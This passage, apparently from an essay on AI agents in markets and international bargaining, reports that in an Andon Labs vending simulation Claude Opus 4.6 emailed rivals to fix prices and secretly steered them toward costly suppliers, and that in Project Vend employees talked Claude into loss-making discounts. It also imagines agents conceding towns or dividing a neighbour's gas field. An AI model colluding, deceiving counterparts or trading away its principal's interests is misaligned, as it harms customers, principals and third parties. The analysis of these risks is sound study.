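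Agents have also fixed prices openly when they could talk to each other. In early 2026 Andon Labs, a company that tests AI agents in business, had several models run competing vending machines in a simulation and told them to do whatever it took to make as much money as possible. Claude Opus 4.6 emailed its rivals to propose common prices, and they agreed. It also steered them towards expensive suppliers while keeping its own good ones secret, much as some states undermine allies they cooperate with. The model may have realised that it was in a simulation, and its instructions came close to encouraging ruthlessness.

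### Harm to the people the agents serve

A cartel benefits the owners of the firms in it, but an agent can also cooperate with the other side at its own principal's expense. In 2025 Anthropic let Claude run a small shop in its San Francisco office for about a month, in an experiment called Project Vend. Employees talked the agent into discounts, it sold metal cubes for less than it had paid for them, and the shop lost money. The shop did much better later that year with newer models and better tools, though people could still persuade the agent to consider bad deals.

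The same weakness would be more serious in a border dispute. If Norland's agent was too keen to agree, Sudland could persuade it to give up towns that a stubborn minister would have kept. Or the two agents might avoid a war by dividing a smaller neighbour's gas field between them. Norland and Sudland would both be safer, but the neighbour would lose out, as the shoppers did.

### How much of this applies to states

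The race for speed is the most relevant finding because it came from the payoffs, not from anything peculiar to finance. Traders kept racing even though regulators had authority over them and they gained nothing as a group. States have a stronger reason to race, since they can lose far more than profit.

Trading failures show how automated systems can go wrong, but they are a poor guide to how much damage similar failures would do in a war. The exchanges cancelled thousands of trades after the flash crash, but a missile strike can't be undone. After its trading software malfunctioned for 45 minutes, Knight had to find outside investors within days and soon merged with another firm, while its customers took their business elsewhere. A country whose air defences failed for that long might have no chance to recover. Trading with a stranger is also much safer than disarming in front of one, because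 firms can sue a partner that breaks a contract.

Regulators want to prevent collusion in markets, though peacemakers would welcome it between armies. It depends on each side seeing quickly what the other has done. In the milk example, a price cut that went unnoticed for thirty days would gain the supermarket about $47,000, after allowing for δ. Even a permanent price war afterwards would cost it only about $17,000, so no punishment could deter the cut. Supermarkets post their prices publicly, but Norland could change its agent's instructions and keep them hidden for years. Agents may therefore find it easier to refrain from visible acts, such as moving launchers to the border, than from secretly improving their software.

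Punishment is also less dangerous in a market than between armed states. A supermarket that punishes a rival loses some profit for a day, and can learn from its mistakes thousands of times. If Norland punished a border violation with missiles, it could start a war before it had a chance to learn from its mistake.

### Firms run largely by agents

The bigger economic question is whether competition will force firms to hand their main decisions to agents, and whether that would benefit their owners and customers. Evidence on pricing software addresses only part of this question. Fish and colleagues cite research by Adams, Fang, Liu and Wang, who found that the AI-related share of pricing jobs has grown more than tenfold since 2010 and that profit margins grew faster at firms that adopted AI pricing. But already successful firms may have been more likely to adopt it, and people at these firms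 still decided what to sell, whom to hire and when to borrow.

A retail chain could produce much better evidence by randomly picking half of 200 similar shops for agents to run, with control over prices, stock, staffing and suppliers, while people managed the rest. After three years it could compare profits, prices, wages and failures, including disasters too rare to show up in a short trial. Researchers could also watch the independent shops nearby. If 30% of those near an agent-run shop handed their decisions to agents, but only 10% of those near the other shops did, competition would be the likely cause.

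No experiment of this kind appears to have taken place. Project Vend comes closest to a real business, but it was a single shop without serious competitors, and its customers worked for the company that made the agent. The German petrol stations competed with each other, but their software set only the price of fuel.
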